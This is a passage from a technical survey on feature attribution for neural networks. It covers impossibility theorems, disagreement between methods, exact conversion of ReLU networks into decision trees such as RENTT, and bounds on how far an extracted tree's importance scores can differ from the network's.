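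Later work qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data. In modified tasks where an image contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. The paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, responded to random weights.

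Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method is right. In the running example, the plain gradient gives x1, x2 and x3 the same score of zero on the trained network. Random weights would usually give some nonzero slopes at the data rows, so the scores would change and the plain gradient would pass.

### Two impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can infer from a feature's score about the network's behavior near an input. Its theorem covers every linear method with the completeness property, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. Roughly, a method is linear if, when a function is a sum of one term per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own term.

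Suppose a user wants to know whether small changes in one feature affect the output, and decides on the basis of the feature's score. The test's sensitivity is its worst-case chance of detecting an effect that exists, and its specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly reporting none. For any such test, the theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves equality. A test that is certain to detect 90% of real effects, for example, can guarantee at most 10% specificity.

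The proof constructs a network with any desired behavior near the input and any desired score. With a single feature, completeness forces the score at x = 1 to equal f(1) − f(0), whatever happens near 1:

| Network | Score at x = 1, baseline 0 | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − relu(1 − 2x) | 1 | 0 |
| relu(2x − 1) + relu(1 − 2x) | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature can have a high score when the function is flat and a score of zero when it is steep. The theorem requires the feature to vary continuously near the input, the baseline to put some weight outside that neighborhood, and the class of possible models to include simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks with ReLU units meet the last condition.

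By definition, the score still measures how the output differs from its value at the baseline. Integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values also still give an unused feature a score of zero. However, a score of zero doesn't prove that the network ignores a feature. Similarly, equal scores for a network and an extracted tree don't guarantee that the two respond alike to a change in the input.

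Some later summaries misdescribe the result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, say it proves that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Sarpong and Commey say it proves that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. Neither description can be right, because integrated gradients meet both of the theorem's conditions.

Because a worst-case theorem may not describe trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. For 20 test examples per data set, they asked whether raising or lowering an individual feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. They found the true answers by running the network on 20 copies of each example, with the feature moved by up to 10% of its range.

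Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but not on images. This fits the theory, since both questions concern small changes and these three methods measure the network's behavior near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can answer such questions reliably from the gradient if the changes are small enough. In the running example, the gradient correctly shows that no tiny change matters at any data row.

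The direct check was also cheaper. The true answer about whether to raise or lower a feature took 20 runs. For tabular data, the Shapley values came from 500 sampled coalitions and 100 background rows, which amounts to 50,000 runs per example if every coalition meets every row. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the network about it. If the output can't change faster than L times the change in one feature, n random queries within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with probability

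$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five queries are enough to reach 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, respond by questioning the axioms. They prove that for a smooth function, any method that is complete, linear and gives unused features zero must have the form

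$$\phi(x) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \text{remainder}$$

where x_0 is any reference point and ⊙ multiplies the two lists feature by feature. If the method's scores also change only gradually as the function changes, the size of the remainder is at most proportional to the function's greatest curvature. On nearly linear functions, all such methods therefore nearly agree with gradient times input, measured from the baseline. The bound is of little use for the running example, where all the bending occurs at sharp corners.

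They conclude that the axioms are too restrictive and keep only linearity. Their alternative assigns scores to simple functions, each equal to 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and adds these to get scores for other functions. In one natural version, a feature's score is the network's average output when that feature is held at its value and the others vary uniformly. With features scaled to run from 0 to 1, this gives x1 and x2 scores of 1 at (1, 1, 2), but it also gives x3, which the network doesn't use, a score of 0.86. This is the network's average output, so x3 gets the same score at every input. Subtracting this average would return x3's score to 0, but without that correction the scores don't identify x3 as unused.

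Caraker and colleagues proved that when two features are interchangeable in the data, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete. Some equally good models rely more on one feature and some rely more on the other. A complete ranking must rank one of the two features above the other, and if it is also faithful to each model, that order must change from model to model, which makes the ranking unstable. In a survey of 77 public data sets, they found unstable rankings in 68%.

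Their remedy is to average the scores over 25 or more retrained models and report ties between interchangeable features. These averages describe what the training procedure tends to produce. They can't replace measuring the network in use, which may rely heavily on one feature of the pair. But a similar conflict arises among several trees extracted from one network, since x1 comes first in some and x2 in others.

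### Disagreement between the methods

Krishna and colleagues found that explanations of the same prediction often disagree. Koenen and Wright argue that most of the disagreement comes from the baselines, so it doesn't necessarily mean that some of the methods are bad. They divide the methods into four groups: plain gradients, methods with a fixed baseline of zero such as gradient times input, methods with a baseline the user chooses, and methods that average over many baselines as Shapley values do.

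They trained networks on simulated outcomes that were sums of separate effects, one for each of 12 features, and repeated each setting 200 times. They correlated each feature's scores across test cases with its true effects instead of comparing ranks. Adding a constant to the scores doesn't change this correlation, so the choice of baseline affects the results less. With features centered at zero, most methods outside the first group correlated strongly with the true effects and so with one another. Gradient times input was less reliable for nonlinear effects. The plain gradient's correlations for continuous features were scattered around zero.

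The plain gradient did far better at identifying which features affect the outcome. Koenen and Wright gave networks 20 features, of which only ten affected the outcome, and checked whether the ten highest scores for each case belonged to those ten features. For linear effects and categorical features, the plain gradient separated the two groups almost perfectly, even with little training data. Methods with a single baseline did noticeably worse, because an important feature gets a low score whenever its value is close to the baseline. The best method for measuring effect size may therefore not be the best for deciding whether a feature matters.

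Koenen and Wright acknowledge that the simulations had no interactions or correlated features. The running example has both, and the plain gradient can't separate x1 and x2 from x3 at any of the example's data rows.

Interactions between features can also make methods disagree, even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x1, x2), at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller number all along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each feature, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer to the other somewhat subjective.

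The same thing happens in the running example. At (1, 0, 1), expected gradients and interventional Shapley values can use the same four data rows as baselines, and both sets of attributions sum to 1/4. Expected gradients give 1/4 to x1 and 0 to x2, while the Shapley values are 3/8 and −1/8. The difference comes from the baseline (0, 1, 1). The straight path from there to (1, 0, 1) keeps x1 + x2 at 1, so the output never changes and neither feature gets credit. The Shapley calculation switches one feature at a time, so x1 and x2 pass through (0, 0) or (1, 1). On the route through (0, 0), removing x2 lowers the output to 0 and adding x1 then restores it.

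## Converting a network exactly into a tree

A tree that imitates a network usually differs from it on inputs that the extraction algorithm did not try. For a network of relu units, an algorithm can avoid this error by building the tree from the network's weights. This tree returns the network's output for every input, so its fidelity is 1 on any set of inputs. But it is a multivariate tree, which means its tests use weighted sums of features instead of single features, and it can have a very large number of leaves.

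### One level for each hidden unit

A relu unit outputs 0 when it is off and its own input when it is on. Once we know the activation pattern, meaning which hidden units are on, the rest of the calculation only adds and multiplies by fixed weights, so the output is a linear formula in the features. An exact tree finds the pattern by testing one hidden unit at each level, and each leaf holds the formula for its pattern.

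In the running example, the root tests whether the first hidden unit is on, which happens when x1 + x2 is above 0.25. The next level tests whether the second unit is on, which happens when x1 + x2 is above 0.75.

| First unit | Second unit | Range of x1 + x2 | Formula in the leaf | Data rows in the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | up to 0.25 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| on | off | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2x1 + 2x2 − 0.5 | none |
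| on | on | above 0.75 | 1 | (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2) |
| off | on | impossible | | none |

No input can reach the last leaf, because x1 + x2 cannot be both below 0.25 and above 0.75. Removing the leaf does not change the function.

In a network with several hidden layers, the tests for later units depend on the branch of the tree. The second example network, g, equals relu(2x2 − 1) + relu(x1 − relu(2x2 − 1)), so its second unit takes the first unit's output as an input. The second unit's test is x1 > 0 if the first unit is off and x1 − 2x2 + 1 > 0 if it is on.

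The general calculation multiplies the weight matrices together and leaves out the units that are off. Let W_0, W_1, ... be the weight matrices of successive layers, with a constant input of 1 added to carry the bias terms. Let A_i be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of hidden layer i that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The effective weights are

$$D_0 = W_0, \qquad D_i = W_i A_i D_{i-1}$$

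The rows of each D_i give the next layer's inputs in terms of the original features, so they supply the coefficients for the tests. The last D_i gives the formula in the leaf. In the running example, the rows of D_0 are (2, 2, 0, −0.5) and (2, 2, 0, −1.5), where the last entry is the bias, and W_1 is (1, −1). With both units on, D_1 is the first row minus the second, or (0, 0, 0, 1), which is the constant 1 in the third leaf.

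With n hidden units, the tree has up to 2^n leaves, which is 4,096 for 12 units and about 8 × 10^28 for 96.

### From all patterns to the patterns in the data

*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) turns this construction into an algorithm called EC-DT, for classifiers with relu units. EC-DT creates both branches for every hidden unit and then calculates the rule for each leaf. When a unit is off, the algorithm sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero before calculating the next layer's tests. It then discards rules whose conditions contradict one another. In the paper's worked example, a small network that computes "x1 or x2, but not both", one of the four rules is contradictory.

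Because EC-DT grows exponentially, Nguyen and colleagues also proposed a smaller hybrid tree called Extended C-Net. It fits an ordinary single-feature tree to the outputs of the last hidden layer, then uses the network's weights to rewrite each test in terms of the original features. They found that EC-DT preserved the network's behavior better, while Extended C-Net produced the most compact trees.

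*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) extends the construction to convolutional and recurrent networks, skip connections and other activation functions. If an activation function has k linear pieces, each test has k branches. A smooth function such as tanh has infinitely many pieces, so an exact tree would need infinitely many branches for a single unit. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) formally proves that every feedforward ReLU network equals some multivariate regression tree.

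One of Aytekin's examples is small enough to read. A network with four hidden units learned to approximate y = x² from 5,000 points between −2.5 and 2.5. The full tree had 16 leaves, but many of its tests were redundant. For example, once x is below −1.16, there is no need to test whether it is below 0.32. Removing these tests left five leaves:

| Range of x | Formula in the leaf |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
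| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

The table shows that the network did not learn the symmetry of x², and that it will become less and less accurate outside the training range, where its output continues in a straight line. This tree is easy to read because it has one feature and five leaves. Aytekin notes that even a single layer of 64 units would produce 2^64 branches, and suggests also removing leaves that no training data reach.

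Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, used the same correspondence in the opposite direction, training multivariate trees by training networks. They point out that M hidden units can represent a tree with 2^M leaves because the branches share weights. Writing out the tree undoes this sharing, so the tree can be much larger than the network.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, made the conversion practical for larger networks by never building most of the tree. Their algorithm, RENTT, works as follows:

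1. Run every data row through the network and record which units of the first hidden layer are on.
2. Create tree nodes only for the patterns that occur.
3. Calculate the effective weights for each of these patterns, which give the tests for the next layer.
4. Repeat for each later layer, and store the final formulas in the leaves.

The tree can't have more leaves than the data has rows, however many hidden units the network has. Monke and colleagues used networks with 12 hidden units for eight data sets, and the resulting trees had between 39 and 398 nodes. The trees had the same accuracy as the networks.

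They also compared RENTT with EC-DT on three classification data sets, training ten networks of each size. Over the sizes they could test, EC-DT's runtime grew roughly as the 19th power of the number of hidden units, and RENTT's as a power between 1.3 and 1.5. Memory use grew as a power of about 8.6 for EC-DT and between 1.7 and 1.9 for RENTT. Extrapolating to 10,000 hidden units gives RENTT a runtime of 3 to 30 minutes and a memory requirement of 31 to 630 gigabytes. It gives EC-DT a runtime of more than 10^57 seconds, which is far too low because the full tree doubles in size with every added unit and so eventually outgrows any fixed power.

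The largest tree came from a network with 96 hidden units that predicts forest type in the Rocky Mountains from 54 features. It had 7,638,684 nodes for 581,012 data rows. Since the number of nodes can't shrink from one level to the next, the bottom level has at least about 79,000 leaves, averaging at most about seven rows each. Nobody can read a tree this size, so Monke and colleagues condense it into feature importance scores.

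RENTT's tree is exact only for activation patterns that occur in the data used to build it. If a new input has a different pattern, the tree has no path for it, and the user needs the original network to add one. In the running example, RENTT would leave out the ramp because none of the four rows lies on it. Removing only impossible patterns would keep the tree exact everywhere, but Monke and colleagues say this would take much more time and memory.

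Other work looks for compact trees in particular settings. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) covers ReLU networks used as controllers. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) derives a tree equivalent to the network for a given set of its decisions.

### The leaves contain the network's gradients

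Impurity importance is hard to apply to an exact tree, because each test can involve every feature and there is no obvious way to divide the credit. RENTT takes its importance scores from the formulas in the leaves instead. For an input x that reaches leaf m, the formula is

$$f(x) = \sum_j w_{m,j}\, x_j + b_m$$

Monke and colleagues call the coefficient w_{m,j} the feature's effect and the product w_{m,j} x_j its contribution. The intercept b_m is the part of the output not attributed to any feature.

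Within a leaf the coefficients are constant, so differentiating the formula gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x) = w_{m,j}, \qquad w_{m,j}\, x_j = x_j\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x)$$

The effect is therefore the network's gradient, and the contribution is gradient times input. This holds everywhere except on the boundaries between leaves, where the slope can change abruptly. Lee and Jaakkola show that the coefficients of each test are also a gradient, that of the corresponding hidden unit's input with respect to the features.

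For these local scores, the tree method and a gradient method are the same. A single backward pass gives an input's scores without a tree. In the timing comparison by Monke and colleagues, RENTT took 0.02 to 0.04 seconds to compute the local scores on each data set, compared with 13 to 28 seconds for LIME and 74 to 198 seconds for SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values. An ordinary gradient calculation has the same speed advantage over LIME and SHAP.

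For classifiers, f here means the score before the final activation function converts it to a probability. Using the score avoids one source of small gradients. In a two-class network, a score of 4 gives a probability of 0.982, and the slope of the probability is only 0.018 times the slope of the score. But ReLU units inside the network can still make the score itself flat.

In the running example, both leaves that contain data have coefficients of zero for all three features, and their intercepts are 0 and 1. Every feature's contribution is therefore zero, and the output equals the intercept.

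The network g has the same outputs on the data but gives quite different feature scores. The input (1, 0, 1) falls in a leaf with the formula x1, so x1 contributes 1. The input (0, 1, 1) falls in a leaf with the formula 2x2 − 1, so x2 contributes 2 and the intercept is −1.

Contributions can also be too large, as on the ramp. In Aytekin's network for x², changing x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 4.23, but the contribution at x = 2 is 3.47 × 2 = 6.94.

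Villani and McBurney give the condition under which the leaf formula also yields Shapley values. If absent features take the value x̄_j, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_j = w_{m,j}\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

as long as the input stays in leaf m no matter which features are absent. At (1, 1, 2), with absent features set to 0, removing both x1 and x2 moves the input to a different leaf. The formula would give zero for x1 and x2, although their true Shapley values are 1/2 each. The condition is most likely to hold when the leaves are large and the reference input is close to the input being explained.

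The exact tree contains the information missing from the contributions. In both tests in the running example, x1 and x2 have equal coefficients and x3 has a coefficient of zero. These tests send each input to either the leaf with output 0 or the leaf with output 1, so x1 and x2 affect the output only through the choice of leaf. RENTT calculates its importance scores using only the coefficients in the leaf, so the scores don't include this effect.

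If a feature has a coefficient of zero in every test and every leaf of the full tree, changing it can't alter the path or the network's output. A feature with a nonzero coefficient in a test may also have no effect, because both branches of the test may lead to the same formula. If the tree is missing paths, a proof that a feature has no effect covers only the regions that the tree includes.

*Analyzing feature importance with neural-network-derived trees* (2024), by Vieira-Manzanera and colleagues, treats a trained classifier as a partition of the input space with a linear model in each part, or leaf. It derives a statistical measure of each feature's relevance from both these models and the decision boundaries between classes.

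The running example suggests why boundaries can help. If the network predicts class 1 when its output is above 0.5, the boundary is the line x1 + x2 = 0.5. Its coefficients are equal for x1 and x2 and zero for x3, as they should be for this network. However, the boundary lies in the ramp leaf, which contains no data. A measure would include it only if the tree included that leaf.

### A global score that counts regions equally

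To get a global score, RENTT first averages the absolute contributions within each leaf, then averages over the leaves that contain data:

$$FC_j = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{1}{n_m} \sum_{x \text{ in leaf } m} |w_{m,j}\, x_j|$$

Here M is the number of these leaves and n_m is the number of data rows in leaf m. Each of these leaves counts equally, regardless of how many rows it contains.

Suppose the data for the running example consist of 999 rows at the original four points and one row on the ramp, at (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). x1 and x2 each contribute 0.5 at that row, and all contributions are zero elsewhere. Three leaves now contain data, so the global score for both x1 and x2 is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Averaging over rows instead would give 0.0005. Removing the row on the ramp would reduce the global scores to zero.

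The score also depends on how the network computes its function. Suppose someone adds a third hidden unit, relu(x1 − 0.5), with an outgoing weight of zero. The network's output stays the same for every input, but the new unit divides the leaf with output 1 into two, one with x1 = 1 and one with x1 = 0. The average is now over four leaves, so the global scores of x1 and x2 fall from 0.17 to 0.125. Averaging over rows instead of leaves would remove this dependence.

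RENTT's global effect averages the coefficients over the leaves in the same way but keeps their signs. For a network that computes |x| with one leaf on each side of zero, the coefficients are −1 and 1, so the global effect is 0 even though x completely determines the output.

### RENTT and the usual importance methods

Monke and colleagues describe RENTT's scores as the ground truth for a network and use them to judge other methods. For local importance they tested LIME, SHAP and BreakDown. BreakDown fixes the features at their actual values one at a time, in a single order, and records how the average prediction changes at each step. For global importance they tested Shapley effects and SAGE.

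One test used data from a known linear formula:

$$y = 4x_1 + x_2 + 0.001x_3$$

The trained network reproduced the function almost perfectly. RENTT's effects matched the function's coefficients, and its global contributions were 0.39 for x1 and 0.1 for x2. The Shapley effects were 0.057 and 0.0034, and the SAGE scores were similar. Monke and colleagues had expected importance scores of 4 and 1. They concluded that Shapley effects and SAGE both greatly underestimate the features' importance and exaggerate the share of the most important one.

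The reported scores are what a correct variance measure should give. For independent features in a linear model, a feature's Shapley effect is its squared coefficient times its variance. If x1 and x2 vary equally, the ratio of their scores should be 16 to 1, and the reported ratio is 16.8 to 1. The sizes of the scores also fit. Features spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 would have Shapley effects of 0.053 and 0.0033, and their average of 0.1 would be in line with RENTT's contributions. The square roots of the reported scores have a ratio of 4.1 to 1, close to the coefficients' ratio of 4 to 1.

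SAGE should agree with Shapley effects here because it measures squared error and the network makes almost no mistakes. The test therefore shows a difference in units and gives no evidence that either method misdescribes the network.

The local scores in the same test differ because of the baseline. SHAP and BreakDown measure contributions relative to the average prediction, which is 0.5, while RENTT measures them from zero. This makes RENTT's contributions larger by 0.4 for x1 and 0.1 for x2 in every row, and its intercept smaller by 0.5. Monke and colleagues include the intercept in the comparison, so these shifts alone should produce a root-mean-square difference of

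$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4^2 + 0.1^2 + 0^2 + 0.5^2}{4}} \approx 0.32$$

The reported difference is 0.326, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across the data. In a second test, where the network computed |x|, the same calculation gives 0.5 and the reported difference is 0.49. Monke and colleagues recognize that the intercept dominates both differences, but keep it in the comparison because they consider it part of each method's explanation.

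RENTT's scores depend on which value of a feature is set to zero. For the real data sets, Monke and colleagues scaled each feature to run from 0 to 1, so a contribution is measured from the feature's lowest value. Reversing the scale, so that x becomes 1 − x, and adjusting the network to match would leave every prediction unchanged. But for a row at x = 0.9 in a leaf with a slope of 1, the contribution would change from 0.9 to −0.1.

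The reported differences are much larger for classification, between 1,696% and 10,379%, probably because the methods explain outputs on different scales. RENTT explains the scores before the final activation function, and these have no upper limit. The other methods' values are small enough to be shares of a probability. In a two-class network, for example, raising the score from 0 to 4 raises the probability by only 0.48, from 0.5 to 0.982.

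The way the percentages were calculated makes them larger still. Monke and colleagues define the relative error as the root-mean-square difference divided by the average size of both methods' scores, but the published local figures match division by the average score of only the method compared with RENTT. On a data set about the acceptability of cars, SHAP and RENTT differ by 5.93 and the relative error is 10,379%, which implies a divisor of 0.057. RENTT's global contributions average about 3.4 on these data. If its local ones are of similar size, dividing by the average of both methods would give roughly 350%.

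Comparing rankings avoids the problem of scale. Monke and colleagues compared the global rankings using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. Agreement between RENTT and Shapley effects was at least 0.82 on five of the eight data sets, but only 0.20 on California house prices, 0.005 on cars and −0.41 on forest types.

Part of this pattern arises because RENTT gives each global contribution a sign. The published scores for the car, house-price and two-class diabetes data reproduce the reported agreement only if negative contributions rank below positive ones. In the car data, the safety rating has a contribution of −3.47, the third largest in absolute value, but it ranks last of the six features, while Shapley effects rank it first.

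| Data set | Agreement with signs (reported) | Agreement by size |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.005 | 0.42 |
| California house prices | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Diabetes, two classes | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The right-hand column ranks RENTT's contributions by absolute size and leaves the Shapley effects as they are. Agreement improves for cars but falls by half for diabetes. In the diabetes data, blood pressure has RENTT's second-largest contribution by size but the lowest Shapley effect. Its contribution is negative, so the signed ranking also puts it last, which hides the disagreement. Even by size, the two measures often rank features differently, as can be expected when one is based on slope and the other on variance.

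Monke and colleagues acknowledge that importance has several meanings and that their comparison may favor the one they chose. RENTT gives the exact slope at an input, so it can serve as ground truth for methods that aim to estimate that slope, but not for methods that measure larger changes.

### Different scores for the same function

In the other main experiment, Monke and colleagues applied each method to the network and to its RENTT tree, then compared the two sets of scores. LIME, SHAP, BreakDown, Shapley effects and SAGE need only a model's outputs, so if two models return the same output for every input, any difference in their scores must come from the scoring procedure. The table shows the relative differences.

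| Data set | LIME | SHAP | BreakDown | Shapley effects | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 20% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Diabetes progression | 12% | 22% | 0.0001% | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| California house prices | 38% | 52% | 4% | 17.9% | 10.1% |
| Diabetes, two classes | 14% | 26% | 0.0005% | 6.1% | 8.6% |
| Iris, three classes | 248% | 270% | 226% | 11.5% | 5.3% |
| Wine, three classes | 150% | 249% | 225% | 7.2% | 4.2% |
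| Cars, four classes | 277% | 274% | 278% | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| Forest, seven classes | – | – | – | 321% | 141% |

They conclude that most of the methods depend on how a model is implemented, especially for classification. Three other causes explain the numbers better.

Random sampling accounts for most of the differences between the tree's and the network's scores in the two global methods, except on the forest data. Both methods estimate scores from random draws, so two runs on the same model would also differ. Outside the forest data, the largest difference between tree and network is 17.9%, for Shapley effects on California house prices. The clearest gap there is for latitude, which scores 0.0107 for the tree and 0.0117 for the network, each with a stated error of 0.0003. This gap is about 2.4 times the combined error, while the gaps for the other seven features are all less than twice theirs.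 Overall, the gaps are slightly larger than the stated errors would predict, so those errors may be a little too small.

Sampling can't explain why the difference jumps to more than 200% for the local methods. BreakDown gave almost identical scores for the network and the tree on the two-class diabetes data, but the scores differed by 225% to 278% on the data sets with three or four classes. Monke and colleagues suggest that the methods may be sensitive to the sharp boundaries of classifiers, or that very low average scores inflate the percentages. However, the two-class network is also a classifier, and its scores almost matched the tree's. Low average scores are not the main cause either, because the absolute difference for BreakDown also rises, from 0.0000003 on the two-class data to 0.09 on the iris data.

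The trees themselves are unlikely to be the cause, because SAGE differed by only 5.3% on the same iris network and tree, even though it too runs both models on many altered inputs. Most plausibly, the software for the local methods handled the two models' outputs differently when there were more than two classes. For instance, it might have explained the probability of one class for the network and another quantity for the tree. Comparing the raw outputs the software received from each model would settle the question.

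The forest data are different because the global methods also disagree between the network and the tree, by far more than their sampling errors. SAGE gives one soil type a score of 0.316 (error 0.008) for the network and −0.83 (error 0.03) for the tree. Most of the tree's SAGE scores are negative, which means that knowing those features makes its predictions worse.

Missing paths in the tree could produce this result. SAGE runs each model on hybrid inputs. The forest data record soil type as 40 yes-or-no features, so replacing one of them alone can produce an input with two soil types or none. Such an input can easily have an activation pattern that never occurs in the data, and RENTT's tree then has no correct path for it. The smaller networks have only 12 hidden units, so hybrid inputs are less likely to produce new patterns in them.

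If this explanation is right, the network and the tree give the same outputs on the 581,012 data rows but differ on some of the hybrid inputs that SAGE uses. A tree that is exact on the data can therefore give wrong importance scores when the measure depends on hybrid inputs. Adding the missing paths would correct the scores, but this requires running the original network on the hybrid inputs, and those runs already provide everything needed to compute the SAGE scores.

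## When agreement in predictions carries over to importance

RENTT's tree for the forest data matched its network on every data row, yet SAGE gave the two models very different scores, probably because SAGE also runs them on inputs outside the data. The same thing can happen with any extracted tree. If a score depends only on a model's outputs, the tree's score can differ from the network's only to the extent that the two models disagree on the inputs used to compute it. People often measure fidelity on different inputs.

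### Permutation importance

The version of permutation importance that needs no labels is the average change in the output when one feature is shuffled:

$$PI_j(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(X) - f(X^{(j)})\bigr|$$

Here X is a random data row, and X^(j) is the same row with feature j taken from another row. Let g be the extracted tree. At any row, the network's change minus the tree's change equals the error f − g at X minus the error at X^(j). The sizes of the two changes therefore differ by at most the sum of the sizes of these errors. Averaging over rows gives

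$$|PI_j(f) - PI_j(g)| \le \mathbb{E}\,|f(X) - g(X)| + \mathbb{E}\,|f(X^{(j)}) - g(X^{(j)})|$$

The first term is the mean disagreement on the data, which ordinary fidelity measures. The second is the mean disagreement on the shuffled rows, many of which are hybrid inputs. For a classifier with outputs of 0 and 1, each term is the share of inputs that the two models classify differently, and the same bound holds for the rise in the error rate.

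In the running example, the single-split tree agrees with the network on 100% of the data, so the first term is zero. Because x1 and x2 are already independent, shuffling x3 produces inputs whose features are all independent. The tree agrees with the network on only 62.5% of such inputs, so the second term for x3 is 0.375.

| Shuffled feature | Score on the network | Score on the single-split tree | Gap | Bound |
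|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The gap equals the bound for all three features. This always happens when the two models agree on the original data and one of them ignores the shuffled feature. Shuffling doesn't change that model's output, so the disagreement on a shuffled row is the change in the other model's output. The two-split tree agrees with the network on every shuffled row, so its gaps are all zero.

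The bound is loose for most real trees. If a tree agrees with a network on 95% of the data and 90% of the shuffled rows, its scores can differ from the network's by up to 0.15. Two features that score 0.30 and 0.05 on the tree could then score 0.15 and 0.20 on the network, which reverses their order. For numerical outputs, the mean disagreement is at most √(1 − R²) standard deviations of the network's output, where R² is the fidelity. If fidelity is 0.9 on both the original and shuffled data, the tree's scores can differ from the network's by up to 0.63 standard deviations. The maximum possible score is 1.41 standard deviations when features are independent.

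The bound doesn't save any computation either, because measuring its second term requires running the network on the shuffled rows, and those runs already give the network's own permutation importance. The bound is useful for identifying which disagreements matter.

### Shapley values

A Shapley value is a weighted average of the differences v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S), with weights that sum to 1. If the tree's expected output is never off by more than some amount, each difference is off by at most twice that amount, and so is their average:

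$$|\phi_j(f) - \phi_j(g)| \le 2 \max_S |v_f(S) - v_g(S)|$$

The table shows the expected outputs for the input (1, 1, 2), with the four data rows as the background.

| Features present | Network | Single-split tree |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| x1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| x2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| x3 | 3/4 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| x1 and x3 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 and x3 | 1 | 1 |
| all | 1 | 1 |

The largest error is 1/4, so the bound is 1/2. The actual gaps are 1/8 for x1, 1/8 for x2 and 1/4 for x3. Fidelity on the data guarantees agreement only in the first and last rows of the table, which give the average output and the prediction. With d features there are 2^d − 2 other coalitions, and a tree's output can be wrong for any of them.

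Using the maximum error is pessimistic, because the gap is also at most the sum of two average errors. The first average is over the coalitions that precede feature j in a random order, and the second is over the same coalitions with j added. Errors on individual hybrid inputs can also cancel, because each v(S) is an average over the background rows.

A tree must match the network very closely to give a useful guarantee about feature importance. Suppose the tree's expected outputs are within 0.02 of the network's for every coalition, so each Shapley value is within 0.04 of the network's. If a prediction differs from the average prediction by 0.3 and that difference is divided among 20 features, their mean Shapley value is 0.015. The 0.04 bound is then too wide to rank most of them.

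### Gradients

However high a tree's fidelity, its gradients can differ from the network's by any amount. Suppose a network returns x for inputs between 0 and 1, and a tree approximates it with 500 equal steps. The tree's error is never more than 0.001, and its fidelity is above 0.99999. But the network's slope is 1 everywhere, while the tree's is 0 except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Adding more leaves reduces the error but doesn't change these slopes.

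Integrated gradients fail on such a tree for the same reason. The slopes along the path add up to zero even when the tree's output differs between the two ends, because the output changes only at the jumps.

A tree that closely matches a network's predictions also approximates the network's average slope over a finite step. If the tree's predictions differ from the network's by at most ε at both ends of a step of length h, their average slopes differ by at most 2ε/h. For an ε of 0.001, this bound is 0.02 when the step is 0.1 and 1 when the step is 0.002. The bound grows without limit as the step shrinks towards zero, so close predictions do not guarantee similar gradients. Trees with linear formulas in their leaves, such as RENTT's, are an exception because their coefficients come from the network's gradients.

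### Shares of output variance

Engineers often compute Sobol indices on a fast surrogate because the original simulation is too slow to run many times. They have therefore studied how far the surrogate's indices can be from the true ones.

*Confidence intervals for sensitivity indices using reduced-basis metamodels* (Janon, Nodet and Prieur, 2011) separates two sources of error in an estimated sensitivity index. Sampling error comes from using a finite number of runs, and surrogate error comes from running the surrogate instead of the original model. The paper estimates a main-effect index by running the model on pairs of inputs that share the value of one feature and are otherwise independent, then taking the slope of the best-fitting line through the pairs of outputs.

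If each true output lies within a known distance of the surrogate's, only a limited range of lines could fit the true outputs. The method calculates lower and upper limits for the slope, then resamples the pairs to allow for sampling error. In a test on a fluid-flow equation with two uncertain inputs, it cut computing time by a factor of nearly six. The published version, *Uncertainties assessment in global sensitivity indices estimation from metamodels* (2014), applies the method to a second type of surrogate.

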